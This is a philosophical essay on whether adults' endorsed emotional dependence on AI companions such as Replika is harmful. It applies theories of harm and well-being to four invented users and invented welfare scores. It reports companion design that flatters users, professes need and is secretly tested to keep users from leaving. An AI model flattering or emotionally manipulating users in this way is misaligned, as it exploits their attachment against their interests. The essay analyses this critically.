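# Whether Endorsed Emotional Dependence on an AI Companion Counts as Harm

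## AI companions, emotional dependence and endorsement

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies sell products designed for this purpose, such as Replika, which its maker calls an "AI best friend". Some people use general-purpose assistants as companions instead. In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, the philosopher Grace Helton (2026) mentions a woman known as Ayrin, who fell in love with her ChatGPT "boyfriend".

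Some adults come to depend emotionally on an AI companion. They know that it is software, they would find it very hard to give up, and they are glad to have it. A user's worried sister will probably think the dependence can still be harmful, and the user will probably answer that it is their own life. The dispute is hard to settle partly because definitions of words like "dependence" and "harm" often assume an answer. We therefore need to define these terms first, in a way that leaves the question open.

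### What builds the bond

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended. Defining companions by use seems right, because a woman who confides in ChatGPT every night and a man who confides in Replika may have the same bond and stand to lose the same thing. Confiding is a small part of what people do with general assistants, though. In the chat histories collected from active ChatGPT users for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations.

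People who want company can use an AI companion at almost any time of day. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, summarises interviews with fourteen Replika users, who talked to the app daily for anything from minutes to hours. Some left it open while they worked, and others saved it for lunch or bedtime.

People form bonds with AI companions while fully aware that no human is on the other end. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares these bonds to the parasocial ones that viewers form with television personalities, which feel intimate despite being one-sided, although a chatbot answers. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who begins a post with "I know this is an AI, a program, a machine" and then worries about what will become of the companion when its owner is no longer there to talk to it.

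Several design features encourage attachment, including memory and constant availability. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues point out in *The Code That Binds Us* that assistants can now store facts about a user and refer back to earlier conversations, and that people usually need repeated contact over time to form a close bond. A companion will also reply at any hour, at little or no cost, and the user need not worry about being a nuisance.

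Companions may also express affection, with messages such as "I missed you". Some users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that went much further, professing to need them and calling the relationship irreplaceable. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. De Freitas thinks that such messages engage users' wish to give care as well as their wish for comfort.

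The last feature is agreement. Language models tend to give the answer a user would prefer, which is known as sycophancy, and Manzini and colleagues worry that this results in a relationship without friction. They think engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product so that people use it longer or more often, adds commercial pressure in the same direction.

De Freitas compares AI companions with objects, celebrities, pets and other people on seven features that should strengthen attachment. Only the companions have all seven. Other people lack two, because they are not available on demand and they judge. The comparison uses ideal types rather than measurements, but it makes it less surprising that people become attached to companions they know are AI.

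Many people who are given a companion chatbot do not keep using it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants were randomly assigned to chat with a companion or play word games each day. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group reported that they had continued at all, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. However, people who seek out a companion may respond differently from those assigned one.

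### Attachment, reliance, dependence and addiction

Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to a companion and takes comfort from it. Psychologists recognise it by four markers, and De Freitas finds all of them among users of AI companions. The attached person keeps the other close, suffers at separation, turns to the other for comfort when distressed, and draws enough security from the bond to go out and do other things. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for the last marker is the most tentative. That marker matters a good deal here, because an attachment is much easier to call good for a person if it helps them do other things than if it keeps them from doing so.

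A person relies on a companion when they need it in order to do something, and they can be reliant without being attached, or attached without being reliant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a language model grade conversations with the chatbot Claude on separate scales for attachment and reliance. Their example of severe attachment is a user who writes "I don't know who I am without you". For severe reliance, it is a user who cannot get through the day without the assistant. Someone could easily score high for reliance and feel nothing for the assistant. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, imagine a visually impaired user who passes up a healthcare assistance programme because an AI assistant already guides them around the city. They call this material dependence. If that user stopped using the assistant, they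 would find it much harder to get around, but they might not be sad.

Emotional dependence is attachment strong enough that the person relies on the companion for emotional support and would find it very hard to give up. This definition is close to the account of Gabriel and colleagues, who place attachment on a spectrum. The unproblematic end is something like a child's attachment to a toy, and emotional dependence begins where parting with the technology becomes emotionally difficult, if not impossible. In such cases, they write, the user's ability to make free and informed decisions "could be diminished", and someone could exploit the user's feelings to manipulate or even coerce them.

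*The Code That Binds Us*, which has several of the same authors, uses stronger wording and says the ability "is diminished". The difference matters because if dependence impairs free choice by definition, no one can freely endorse their own dependence, and the definition alone settles the argument. The weaker wording is better. Someone who would find it almost unbearable to leave a spouse may still be staying freely. Whether dependence on an AI companion impairs choice, and in whom, is an empirical question. Gabriel and colleagues themselves note that people regularly form emotional dependencies on each other.

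Other definitions settle different parts of the question in advance. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in people's dealings with AI agents, has a category called unhealthy dependency. In its emotional form, users come to rely on the agent for support that they once sought from people. This definition requires displacement, so it would exclude a person who depends heavily on a companion but sees their friends as much as ever, as well as a person who never had any friends to displace.

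Addiction involves more than emotional dependence. *Frictionless Love* (2026) applies a standard list of six signs of addiction to companions: the activity dominates the person's life, they use it to regulate their emotions, they need more and more of it, they suffer when it stops, it damages their relationships or work, and they try to quit and relapse. Emotional dependence almost always involves using the companion for comfort and feeling distress at losing it, but it does not imply the other four signs. Failed attempts to quit are probably the main reason addiction sounds like a misfortune, because they show that a person is at odds with their own behaviour, but someone who values the bond may never have tried to quit.

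### Four grades of endorsement

People who depend on an AI companion may welcome that dependence or regret it. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad to be venting to an AI because there seemed to be no one else. Questionnaires can easily miss whether users welcome their dependence. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes statements such as "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life" among its items for measuring emotional dependence. A contented user and a regretful one could both agree with that statement.

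Endorsement is a person's approval of their own dependence, and it comes in grades.

The lowest level of endorsement is liking the bond, where the person finds the conversations pleasant and looks forward to them. Liking is weak evidence of any stronger endorsement. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave a thumbs-up, which records how an exchange felt at the time, more often than usual in conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

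Approving of something is a judgement, and it can conflict with liking it. Knox and colleagues use the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. That person likes cigarettes but does not approve of smoking. A user approves of depending on an AI companion when they think about that dependence and are content to be someone who has it.

A user's approval of their dependence is reflective if it persists after informed and unhurried thought. To be informed, the user should know that the companion is software, roughly how the company makes money from the bond, what techniques it uses to strengthen the bond, and that it may change or withdraw the product. They should also have some idea of what the companion has replaced in their life. Philosophers sometimes speak of ideal preferences, which Manzini and colleagues explain as those a person would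 have if fully informed and able to deliberate clearly and rationally. Nobody meets that standard, and reflective endorsement is the closest an actual person can come to it.

The most demanding grade is approval after a period without the companion. People can learn things from time away that they can't learn by reflection alone, such as how they spend their evenings without the companion. In the closest experiment so far, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they also reported using it less, although the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. This is at least a hint that a break can change what people want, but it is little evidence about emotional dependence. The participants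 mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, and the researchers did not measure endorsement. They also accepted only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who would have found it very hard.

It is unclear how long such a break should last. A dependent person may spend the first days mostly missing the companion, and a judgment made then would be no more trustworthy than one made during a pleasant chat.

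### Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev

Real cases combine many factors, so it helps to compare four invented users who differ in ways that matter. All four are adults who know the companion is software, depend on it emotionally and say they are glad of it. None has yet tried going without it for a while.

Ana depends strongly on her AI companion and would be distraught to lose it. She has a job she likes and friends she sees, and the rest of her life has not obviously suffered. She has read about how companions work and how the companies behind them make money, has taken time to think about her own case, and endorses her dependence.

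Since his wife died, Ben has let his last friendships lapse, and he calls his AI companion the best part of his life. He may be right, but the rest of his life has shrunk, and it is hard to tell how much of that came from grief and how much from the companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey that followed Character.AI users for about a year, links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being, which is the pattern someone worried about Ben would fear.

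Chloe is content and no worse off by any measure, including her mood, friendships, sleep and savings. But her attachment grew through messages that the company had secretly tested for how well they kept users from logging off. Critics of the industry usually expect such methods to leave users worse off. Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue in *Cruel companionship* that the design of some companions deepens users' dependence, often harming their well-being. Chloe's dependence was deepened in this way without that harm. She does not know about the testing, so her approval is not fully informed, and it is unclear whether she would still approve if she found out.

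Dev is housebound and has little chance of human company. He says he prefers his AI companion to people. That may be true, but he may also have sensibly stopped wanting what he cannot have, and it is not obvious that he could tell the difference. Taking the companion away would leave him with very little, so anyone who objects to his dependence has to consider what he would have instead.

### The argument that there is no harm

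A defender of these users can put the case in five steps:

1. The user values the dependence on informed reflection.
2. What a person values in this way is not bad for them.
3. Harm requires leaving a person worse off or wronging them.
4. Consent removes the wrong.
5. So there is no harm.

The argument fits Ana best. It is appealing because accepting it means treating the user as we treat most adults who arrange their lives around something others find strange.

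Premise 1 is false for any user whose approval rests on ignorance, haste or mere liking. Chloe's approval currently rests partly on ignorance.

Premise 2 is false if something can be bad for a person no matter how carefully they have considered it or how much they value it. Isolation, as in Ben's case, is the obvious candidate.

Premise 3 is false if a person can suffer harm by losing something they have an interest in keeping, even when they are no worse off overall and nobody has wronged them.

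Premise 4 is false if some wrongs are still wrong even when the victim agrees to them, or if the user's agreement didn't cover what the company did.

Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion does not quite follow, because a dependence that is not bad for someone can still leave them worse off. Ben's companion might be good for him and still leave him worse off than he would have been with his friends, if it has replaced something better. The defender therefore needs a stronger version of premise 2, namely that a dependence a person reflectively values does not leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

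The other gap is between valuing and consenting. Manzini and colleagues give the usual conditions for valid consent: the person has the capacity to decide, decides voluntarily, and knows the relevant facts. Consent is also given to something specific, normally before it happens. Chloe agreed to chat with a companion, but she never agreed to let the company test messages on her until it found the ones that kept her from leaving. Being pleased with the result doesn't mean she agreed to the method.

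## Harm: being worse off, losing an interest and being wronged

To defend these four users, one has to show that their dependence leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise have been. That claim already contains a theory of harm, probably the most widely held one, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an event harms a person if their life goes worse than it would have gone without the event. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, puts it more exactly: we take the closest possible world in which the event does not happen, meaning the one that otherwise most resembles ours, and ask whether the person is better off there. As a formula:

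harm to a person = welfare without the event − welfare with the event

A positive result means the event harmed the person, and a negative result means it benefited them. The formula works with any theory of what makes a life go well.

It measures harm overall, but an event can also harm someone in one respect while benefiting them on the whole, which philosophers call pro tanto harm. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022) gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. She may be better off overall, but the injury is still a harm. Similarly, Ben could lose friendships because of his companion, and the companion could still be good for him on balance.

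### Four scores for Ben

Suppose we could score Ben's welfare from 0 to 100, averaged over the five years after he first opened the app. The numbers are invented. With the companion as it is, Ben scores 50.

| Baseline | Ben's score on that baseline | Minus his actual 50 | Verdict on the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companion, and still alone | 40 | −10 | Benefit |
| The same companion without engagement optimisation | 60 | 10 | Harm |
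| Renewed friendship with people | 75 | 25 | Greater harm |

Ben's actual life is the same in every row, but the verdict changes from benefit to harm.

Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, thinks that all claims of harm have the form "this event rather than that one caused this outcome rather than that one", where the actual outcome is the worse of the two for the person. Northcott compares two people with dim vision. One lost full sight in an accident, and the other was blind until a surgeon operated. They see equally badly, but we would say that only the accident victim suffered harm, because we compare the victim's dim vision with full sight and the patient's with blindness. On this view, a single event can harm someone relative to one alternative but not relative to another.

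Northcott argues that once we have fixed the comparison, whether there is harm is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened. But we still need a way to fix it, or each side could pick whichever row suits it. Thieme argues in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that situations raise questions about what is good for a person, and that only some alternatives are directly relevant to those questions. Ben's sister and the app's designers are probably asking different questions, so they need different baselines.

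### Which baseline answers which question

Whether the product harms Ben depends on how his life with it compares with the life he would have had without it. Without it, he might have stayed lonely, as in the first row, or loneliness might eventually have driven him back to his friends, as in the last row. If p is the probability that he would have gone back, his expected score without the companion is 40 + 35p. This is higher than 50, his score with the companion, when p is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. The companion therefore raised his expected score if p was 0.1 and lowered it if p was 0.5. Ben and his sister could disagree about whether it harmed him only because they disagree about p.

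Stopping now is also different from never having started. Emotional dependence makes a companion very hard to give up, so quitting today would probably make Ben worse off for a while, even if he would have been better off never downloading the app. His misery in the first week without it would show that losing the companion hurts him, but it would be poor evidence that the companion had been good for him.

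Whether someone is worse off also depends on the period considered. Northcott discusses a case from the philosopher Matthew Hanser in which an accident shatters a man's legs and surgeons give him better, bionic ones. The accident is bad for him in the short run but good in the long run. Ben's companion may have done the reverse, getting him through the first winter after the funeral and then keeping him at home for the next four years.

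A designer deciding whether to drop engagement optimisation should compare Ben's companion with the same companion without the optimisation. On the invented scores, the optimisation makes Ben 10 points worse off, even though he is still 10 points better off with the product than alone. The company therefore can't answer a complaint about the optimisation by pointing out that he would be lonelier without the app.

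Some features are hard to subtract in this way. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that human-like qualities are both a source of risk in these products and essential to their purpose. They add that these qualities come mainly from the chatbot's language, so developers may not be able to control them fully. Without its human-like qualities, Ben's companion might no longer be a companion, and we would be back to comparing his life with the one in the first row. Engagement optimisation is easier to remove, although a company might say it could not afford to run the app without it.

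Ben's sister may be asking whether his life is going as well as it could. If so, renewed friendship is the right baseline, and the 25-point gap is a good reason to invite him to dinner. But the gap doesn't yet justify a complaint against the company, because almost everyone is worse off than they would be in some other possible life. Northcott adapts an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman about a person who lives happily in one country but would have been happier in another. For Dev, who is housebound, renewed friendship is hardly a realistic comparison unless someone is prepared to visit him.

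Another possible baseline is what a person ought to have had. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that we can harm someone by "denying him what is due to him", even if we leave him no worse off than before. If companies owe bereaved users a product that does not exploit their grief, Ben's 10-point loss from the optimisation could be harm in Raz's sense. The 25-point gap would not be, because no company owed him friends.

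### Rival apps and missed benefits

The counterfactual account has trouble with cases of pre-emption, where something else would have caused the same damage. In an example from *Harm* (Rabenberg 2015), Jim breaks a man's arm, and if he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The man is no worse off than he would have been without Jim's act, so the account implies that Jim hasn't harmed him, although he plainly has.

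Such cases could easily arise in the market for AI companions. Suppose that Ben would otherwise have downloaded a rival app the same evening, and that it was optimised in the same way and would have affected him in the same way. The company that sold him his companion then made no difference to his welfare, and it could offer this as an excuse. The rival's maker could have offered the same excuse if Ben had chosen its app.

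Rabenberg considers this problem fatal to the account. Northcott thinks it is too early to say so, because people's judgements about pre-emption are unstable. In one case, a hotel guest returns an unused drink coupon, and the receptionist, who has plenty of others, gives it to a new arrival. The new arrival uses it and gets ill from the drink. The case has the same structure as others where people do see harm, but most people deny that the guest who returned the coupon harmed anyone.

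If we want to know how products of this kind affect Ben, we can avoid the problem by ignoring the rival and comparing his life with one that contains no such product. That doesn't settle whether this particular company harmed him, which a court would probably want to know.

The formula may count too many missed benefits as harms. Hanna discusses a case in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the formula implies that Batman's change of mind harmed Robin. Many people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. Hanna accepts that Robin was harmed, though only very slightly, and suggests that anyone who disagrees could require a minimum loss before calling something harmful.

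Hanna also denies that the account turns every missed benefit into a harm. Suppose the maker of Ben's companion built a prompt encouraging users to phone a friend, then cancelled it the week before release. If Ben would have followed the prompt and been better off, the cancellation harmed him. But if nobody at the company ever thought of such a prompt, there is no obvious event we could remove to give Ben the benefit.

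Northcott thinks norms also affect which omissions we count as harms. If a friend agrees to water someone's plants and forgets, the friend has harmed the owner. The Queen of England didn't water them either, but nobody would say she harmed the owner. Whether a company that never encourages Ben to see people is more like the friend or the Queen depends on what responsibilities it took on when it sold him a companion.

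### Worse off than before, or simply badly off

On the temporal account, a person suffers harm if they are worse off than they were before. Suppose that Ben scored 80 while his wife was alive, 30 in the month before he downloaded the app, and 50 on average since. He is much worse off than when he was married, but better off than just before he started using the companion. Because grief tends to ease, he would have averaged 40 without the companion even if he had stayed alone, so the company can claim credit for at most half of the rise from 30 to 50.

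That is one reason Northcott prefers to ask what would otherwise have happened. Another is that someone can do harm by preventing an improvement. A person who stops a surgeon from curing a blind patient harms the patient, even though the patient's sight is no worse than before.

Unruh defends the temporal comparison by distinguishing whether a person is in a harmed state from whether somebody harmed them. When a doctor slows a dying patient's decline, the patient still suffers harm, but it is implausible that the doctor harms them. Ben has likewise suffered harm since his wife died, and the companion app did not cause it. Unruh also considers a doctor whose drug delays a patient's recovery. This doctor makes the patient's existing harm worse by prolonging it. If the companion has kept Ben from rebuilding his life, it may likewise have prolonged the harm that began when his wife died.

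*What it means for an event to harm* defends the related view that an event harms a person if it causes them to be worse off than before. On this view, the companion harmed Ben in one respect if it caused his last friendships to lapse, but not if grief alone did.

Non-comparative accounts hold that harm is a bad condition, regardless of how the person would otherwise have fared. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) argues that comparative accounts cannot easily explain why preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more than providing benefits of similar size. As Rabenberg presents Shiffrin's own view, harm is a condition that clashes with a person's will or is deeply foreign to it.

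This view helps the defender. It implies that Ben's dependence does not harm him, because he wants his companion, although losing his friends might harm him if he minds it. Chloe's case is less clear, because she might object strongly if she learned about the secret testing. Rabenberg replies that people can want the harm they suffer, as masochists do. If so, Ben's approval does not rule out harm.

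The philosopher Elizabeth Harman instead identifies harm with bad states, such as pain, disease and deformity, that are worse than a healthy bodily state. Shiffrin objects that many harms do not affect health, and Ben's isolation might be one of them. Rabenberg considers a broader version that sets a minimum acceptable level for each part of well-being. If friendship is one of those parts, Ben and Dev are in a harmed state and Ana is not, however much Ben and Dev like their companions.

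Rabenberg rejects even this version. If a brain injury leaves a genius with average intelligence, the genius has been harmed but is not badly off. A person can also be badly off because someone has only partly helped them. Rabenberg imagines a magician who replaces a patient's missing arm with a mediocre one that hurts when raised. The magician has not harmed the patient, and Dev's companion may likewise be a partial help rather than a harm.

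Unruh's solution is to combine the two approaches. A person with welfare W suffers harm if W < T or W < C, where T is a threshold for being badly off and C is a comparative baseline, which Unruh takes to be the person's earlier well-being. Ben meets the second condition because his welfare fell from 80 to 50, but this doesn't show what the companion contributed to the fall.

Rabenberg's principle fits Ben more closely. It holds that a person suffers harm if something prevents them from gaining a benefit in some respect and thereby leaves them badly off in that respect. Ben is badly off for friendship, so his companion harms him on this principle if it keeps him that way. The year-long survey of Character.AI users found a pattern consistent with companions having this effect, but we can't infer from it what happened to Ben. If Ana's companion merely kept her from adding one more friend to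 a good circle, it would not have harmed her on Rabenberg's principle, though it would have on the counterfactual account if the extra friend would have made her life better.

### Interests that remain when wants change

Legal philosophers often discuss harm in terms of interests. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), the first volume of a work on what the state may make criminal, defines harm in its broad sense as a setback to an interest. Feinberg explains in *Harm and Self-Interest* that a person has an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out.

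Some interests exist because of what we want. Feinberg calls these ulterior interests, and his examples include writing a book and raising a family. We lose such an interest if we stop wanting the thing. Welfare interests are interests in things we need, such as health, whatever our other goals are. Some of these things are good for us even if we don't want them.

A user's approval can therefore remove some interests and leave others in place. If Ben once hoped to start a sailing club with his friends and no longer cares about it, he has lost that interest along with the wish. He still has his welfare interests, which on Feinberg's list include emotional stability and the capacity to engage normally with other people and to enjoy and maintain friendships.

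The listed interest is in the capacity for friendship, which someone can have without using it. A hermit who could make friends but prefers solitude has not lost that capacity. Ben's lack of friends is therefore not enough to show a setback. His interest would be set back if years with a companion that never argues had left him unable to tolerate people who do, whether or not he minded or even noticed.

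A defender could answer that welfare interests matter as means to other goals, and that Ben's remaining goals do not require friends. But his goals may change, and the company may change or close the app. He has reason to keep the capacity for friendship even if he does not need it now, much as people keep savings.

Emotional stability raises a different problem. Ana is stable now, perhaps more so than she would be without the companion, but her stability depends on a product that a company can withdraw. Being at risk of a loss is different from suffering it, and people who depend on a spouse run a similar risk. As long as the companion works well, dependence does not seem to have set back her interest in stability.

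Dependence does give Ana something new to lose. Feinberg observes that when one person depends wholly on another's help, the helper's good becomes, in effect, one of the dependent person's welfare interests. Ana's dependence is not total, but she has a similar interest in her companion's continued existence. A company that shut it down overnight or a well-meaning relative who deleted it would set back that interest.

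### Consent and the narrower sense of harm

Feinberg also uses "harm" in a narrower sense. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he explains that a setback to a person's interests is harm in this sense only if it also wrongs them by violating their rights. He uses this sense in the harm principle, which holds that preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law.

Consent matters here because, under the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, a person is not wronged by something they consent to. *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) examines Feinberg's use of the maxim and states it for conduct to which the person has "fully consented". What makes consent valid is a separate question.

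In Feinberg's example, one man sells another marijuana at the buyer's request. The drug may damage the buyer's lungs as much as if the seller had forced it on him. If it does, the buyer has suffered harm in the broad sense. But if his consent was genuine, the seller has not wronged him, so there is no harm in the narrow sense.

Ben may be in the buyer's position. If he validly agreed to what the company did, it has not wronged him, but any damage to his capacity for friendship is still a setback to his interests. That setback would be a harm in the broad sense even though Ben himself let his friendships lapse, because Feinberg allows that people can invade their own interests through negligence or perversity.

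Chloe may have been wronged without any setback to her interests. She is no worse off by any measure, but she never agreed to the secret testing. If the testing violated her rights, it was what Feinberg calls a non-harmful wrong, which he considers rare. Hanna warns against inferring harm from bad behavior, noting that we are more likely to call an act harmful if we think it is wrong. Someone could still argue that control over one's own choices is part of well-being, in which case Chloe is worse off.

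These distinctions show a weakness in the defender's argument. Under its third premise, a wrong alone can count as harm, whereas Feinberg's narrow sense requires both a wrong and a setback. If consent removes the wrong, as the fourth premise holds, that can rule out harm only in the narrow sense. To rule out harm in the broad sense, the defender has to show that the dependence sets back none of the user's interests, which consent cannot establish.

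The maxim may also have exceptions. Some philosophers argue that certain duties bind us whatever the other person agrees to. If a company's duty not to exploit a widower's grief is one of them, the company could wrong Ben even with his valid consent.

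## Well-being: whether an attachment a person values can be bad for them

Ben's scores in the last section, 50 with his companion and 75 with renewed friendships, assumed that we already knew what to measure. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might put the companion higher. We also need some idea of what makes a life go well to test the defender's second premise, that what a person values on informed reflection is not bad for them.

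The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes well-being as what is non-instrumentally good for a person. Money is good only for what we can get with it, while pleasure is good in itself if anything is. Philosophers disagree about whether friendship is more like money or more like pleasure, and much of the dispute about Ben depends on which view is right. Well-being also differs from moral and aesthetic worth, so someone who finds it undignified for a widower to love a chatbot has not yet shown that it is bad for him.

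The philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes as standard. L. W. Sumner defended another view, that welfare is informed and autonomous happiness.

| Theory | A person's life goes well to the extent that | Can something they value on reflection be bad for them? |
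|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | it contains more pleasure than pain | Yes, if it brings pain or crowds out greater pleasure |
| Actual-desire theory | it fulfils the desires they have | Yes, if it frustrates other desires that matter more to them |
| Informed-desire theory | it matches the life they would want if they knew all the non-evaluative facts | Only if they would want something else more |
| Objective list theory | it contains certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge | Yes, if it costs them one of those goods |
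| Sumner's theory | they are happy with it, and their happiness is informed and autonomous | Only if they would have more such happiness without it |

A non-evaluative fact is one like how many hours Ben spends on the app. Whether those hours are a waste is an evaluative question.

### Pleasure

Hedonists think that pleasure is good for us because it is pleasant, and that nothing else is good for us in itself. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures and pains by their intensity and duration, so the simplest version is:

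well-being = total (intensity × duration) of pleasures − total (intensity × duration) of pains

A hedonist would say Ana's companion is good for her because she enjoys it and the rest of her life has not obviously suffered. Her approval is not what makes it good, so if the companion left her anxious most nights, the hedonist would say it was bad for her however warmly she approved of it.

Ben's case depends on how he spends his time. Suppose he talks to his companion for three hours every evening, with pleasure at an intensity of 4. That gives him 84 units of pleasure a week. Two four-hour dinners a week with friends, at an intensity of 9, would give him 72. The companion provides more pleasure in total because he talks to it every night, even though the dinners are more than twice as enjoyable per hour. His sister would have to point to effects on the rest of his week, perhaps how much better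 he sleeps after seeing people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known objection to this arithmetic. In it, a person chooses between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which has very mild pleasures but can last as long as the person likes. On Bentham's view, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough. Many people would still choose the human life. Anyone who feels similarly about Ben's evenings probably thinks that something besides the amount of pleasure matters.

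John Stuart Mill tried to fix this by saying that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, and that the competent judges are people who have experienced both kinds. Ben is unusually well qualified to judge, since he has had a wife, friends and an AI companion. But when he calls the companion the best part of his life, he is comparing it with the rest of his current life. He hasn't said he prefers it to what he used to have.

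### The experience machine and the deceived businessman

Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel. Anyone who plugged in would stay for life and would not know they were in the machine. If only pleasure matters, and the machine is pleasant enough, people should plug in. Nozick thought this would be a big mistake, because we want to do things and to be a certain way, as well as to have experiences.

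*What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) retells a similar case, in which a businessman dies believing that his family loves him and his community respects him. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his neighbours wanted his charitable donations. A hedonist has to say that his life went very well, which many people find hard to accept.

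Unlike the businessman, who has something terrible to find out, Ben already knows that his companion is software. The cases are similar in that Ben also feels cared for, although his companion does not care about him.

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, Sumner explains why this difference matters. We are likely to be hurt and angry if we discover that other people faked their feelings for us, and the best explanation is that we cared about how things really were, as well as how they seemed. Someone who has always known that a companion has no feelings for them, and is content anyway, may never have cared about that in the same way.

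The machine is also total and permanent. Sumner suggests thinking instead about smaller illusions that people enter knowingly and leave again, like films or the holodeck in *Star Trek*, and says it seems "excessively puritanical" to insist that reality is always better for us. Ana's evenings with her companion fit this description quite well, while Ben is closer to living in the holodeck.

Sumner adds that our reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine may come partly from practical fears, such as a power failure or sadistic operators. Nozick asks us to ignore these fears, but users of AI companions can't, because a company can change the product. So part of the intuition against the machine also applies to AI companions, as a worry about risk rather than illusion.

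Knowing that a companion is software may also be less protective than it sounds. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) each kept a journal while using Replika for about two weeks in 2023. The app told one of them "We are a real person in your phone". All three knew how language models work, yet they found themselves wondering whether there was intent behind its messages, and one briefly suspected it of sarcasm. Three journals can't show how common this is, and a passing thought is a long way from the businessman's lifelong mistake. But a user can have the right general belief about a companion and still respond to it as if that belief were false. (False beliefs can also threaten a person's self-government, which is a separate problem.)

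Nozick's own objection doesn't depend on deception, either. Someone who plugged into the experience machine and remembered doing so would still not be writing a novel. Similarly, if Ben wants to be a good friend to somebody, he doesn't become one by knowing that his companion is software.

### Getting what one wants

Desire theories explain the businessman's case easily. He wanted his family to love him, and they didn't. For Ben, the more precise question is what he wants from the companion. It satisfies a desire for something that will respond when he talks about his day, but not a desire for someone to miss him when he is away, and Ben knows that it doesn't miss him.

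The simplest desire theory of well-being counts only what a person wants now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this with the example of a furious teenager who wants to shoot himself to get back at his mother. It makes more sense to consider desires over a whole life, but adding them up creates a problem. Parfit imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. If every fulfilled desire adds to well-being, starting to take the drug would be a good way to improve one's life.

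A companion could raise Ben's total of satisfied desires in a similar way, by giving him a craving each evening and then satisfying it. Ben enjoys the conversations, so he is better off than the person in Parfit's example. But the number of times he has wanted to open the app and then opened it is weak evidence of how well his life is going.

A better version of the desire theory gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole. This supports Ana's case, because she has thought about being someone who depends on a companion and is content with it. That attitude should count for more than her wish to log on after dinner.

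People can also form a desire about their whole life without knowing the alternatives. The encyclopedia gives the example of an orphan raised in a monastery, who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what working as a cook or a gardener would be like. A user who has never had a close friend might prefer a companion for the same reason. Ben knows what friendship is like, although he may not know what it would be like now that he is a widower.

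On the informed-desire theory, the monk's case depends on what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. Of the three standard theories, this one gives the defender the most support, because reflective endorsement comes close to a fully informed desire. But the defender needs to show that a person would prefer the attachment to the alternatives, not just approve of it. Ana might approve of her dependence but, if she were fully informed, prefer to have spent those evenings learning to play the cello.

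Ben's sister may be sure that he would want his friends back if he saw clearly what he has lost. But on the encyclopedia's account, satisfying a desire benefits a person only if they actually have that desire. If Ben doesn't want friends, having them would not benefit him on this theory, even if a better-informed Ben would want them. Anyone who thinks friends would benefit him anyway has moved to an objective list theory and is using informed desires as evidence of what is on the list.

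In John Rawls's example of the grass-counter, a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, as long as she isn't suffering from a neurosis. Others can't believe that. They would probably disagree in the same way about Ben if he were perfectly informed and wanted nothing but his companion.

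Desire theories may also get the order of explanation backwards. As Aristotle observed, we want things because we think they are good. Ben wants to talk to his companion because he thinks comfort and attention are good. If he is wrong about how good they are, or about whether he is getting them, it seems odd to say that wanting them makes up for the mistake.

### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

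Sumner keeps the idea that people have authority over their own welfare, but adds conditions. As Petersen sets out the theory, a person's welfare consists in being authentically satisfied with the conditions of their life. To be authentic, the satisfaction must not rest on false beliefs about parts of life that matter to them, or result from influences such as coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. A person is informed enough when no further information would change their assessment.

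Ana seems to meet the first condition, but Ben may not. He knows that his companion is software, but he may not know whether grief or the companion ended his friendships. If learning that it was the companion changed how he felt about his life, his present happiness would not count as welfare. Whether either of them meets the second condition depends on what autonomy requires.

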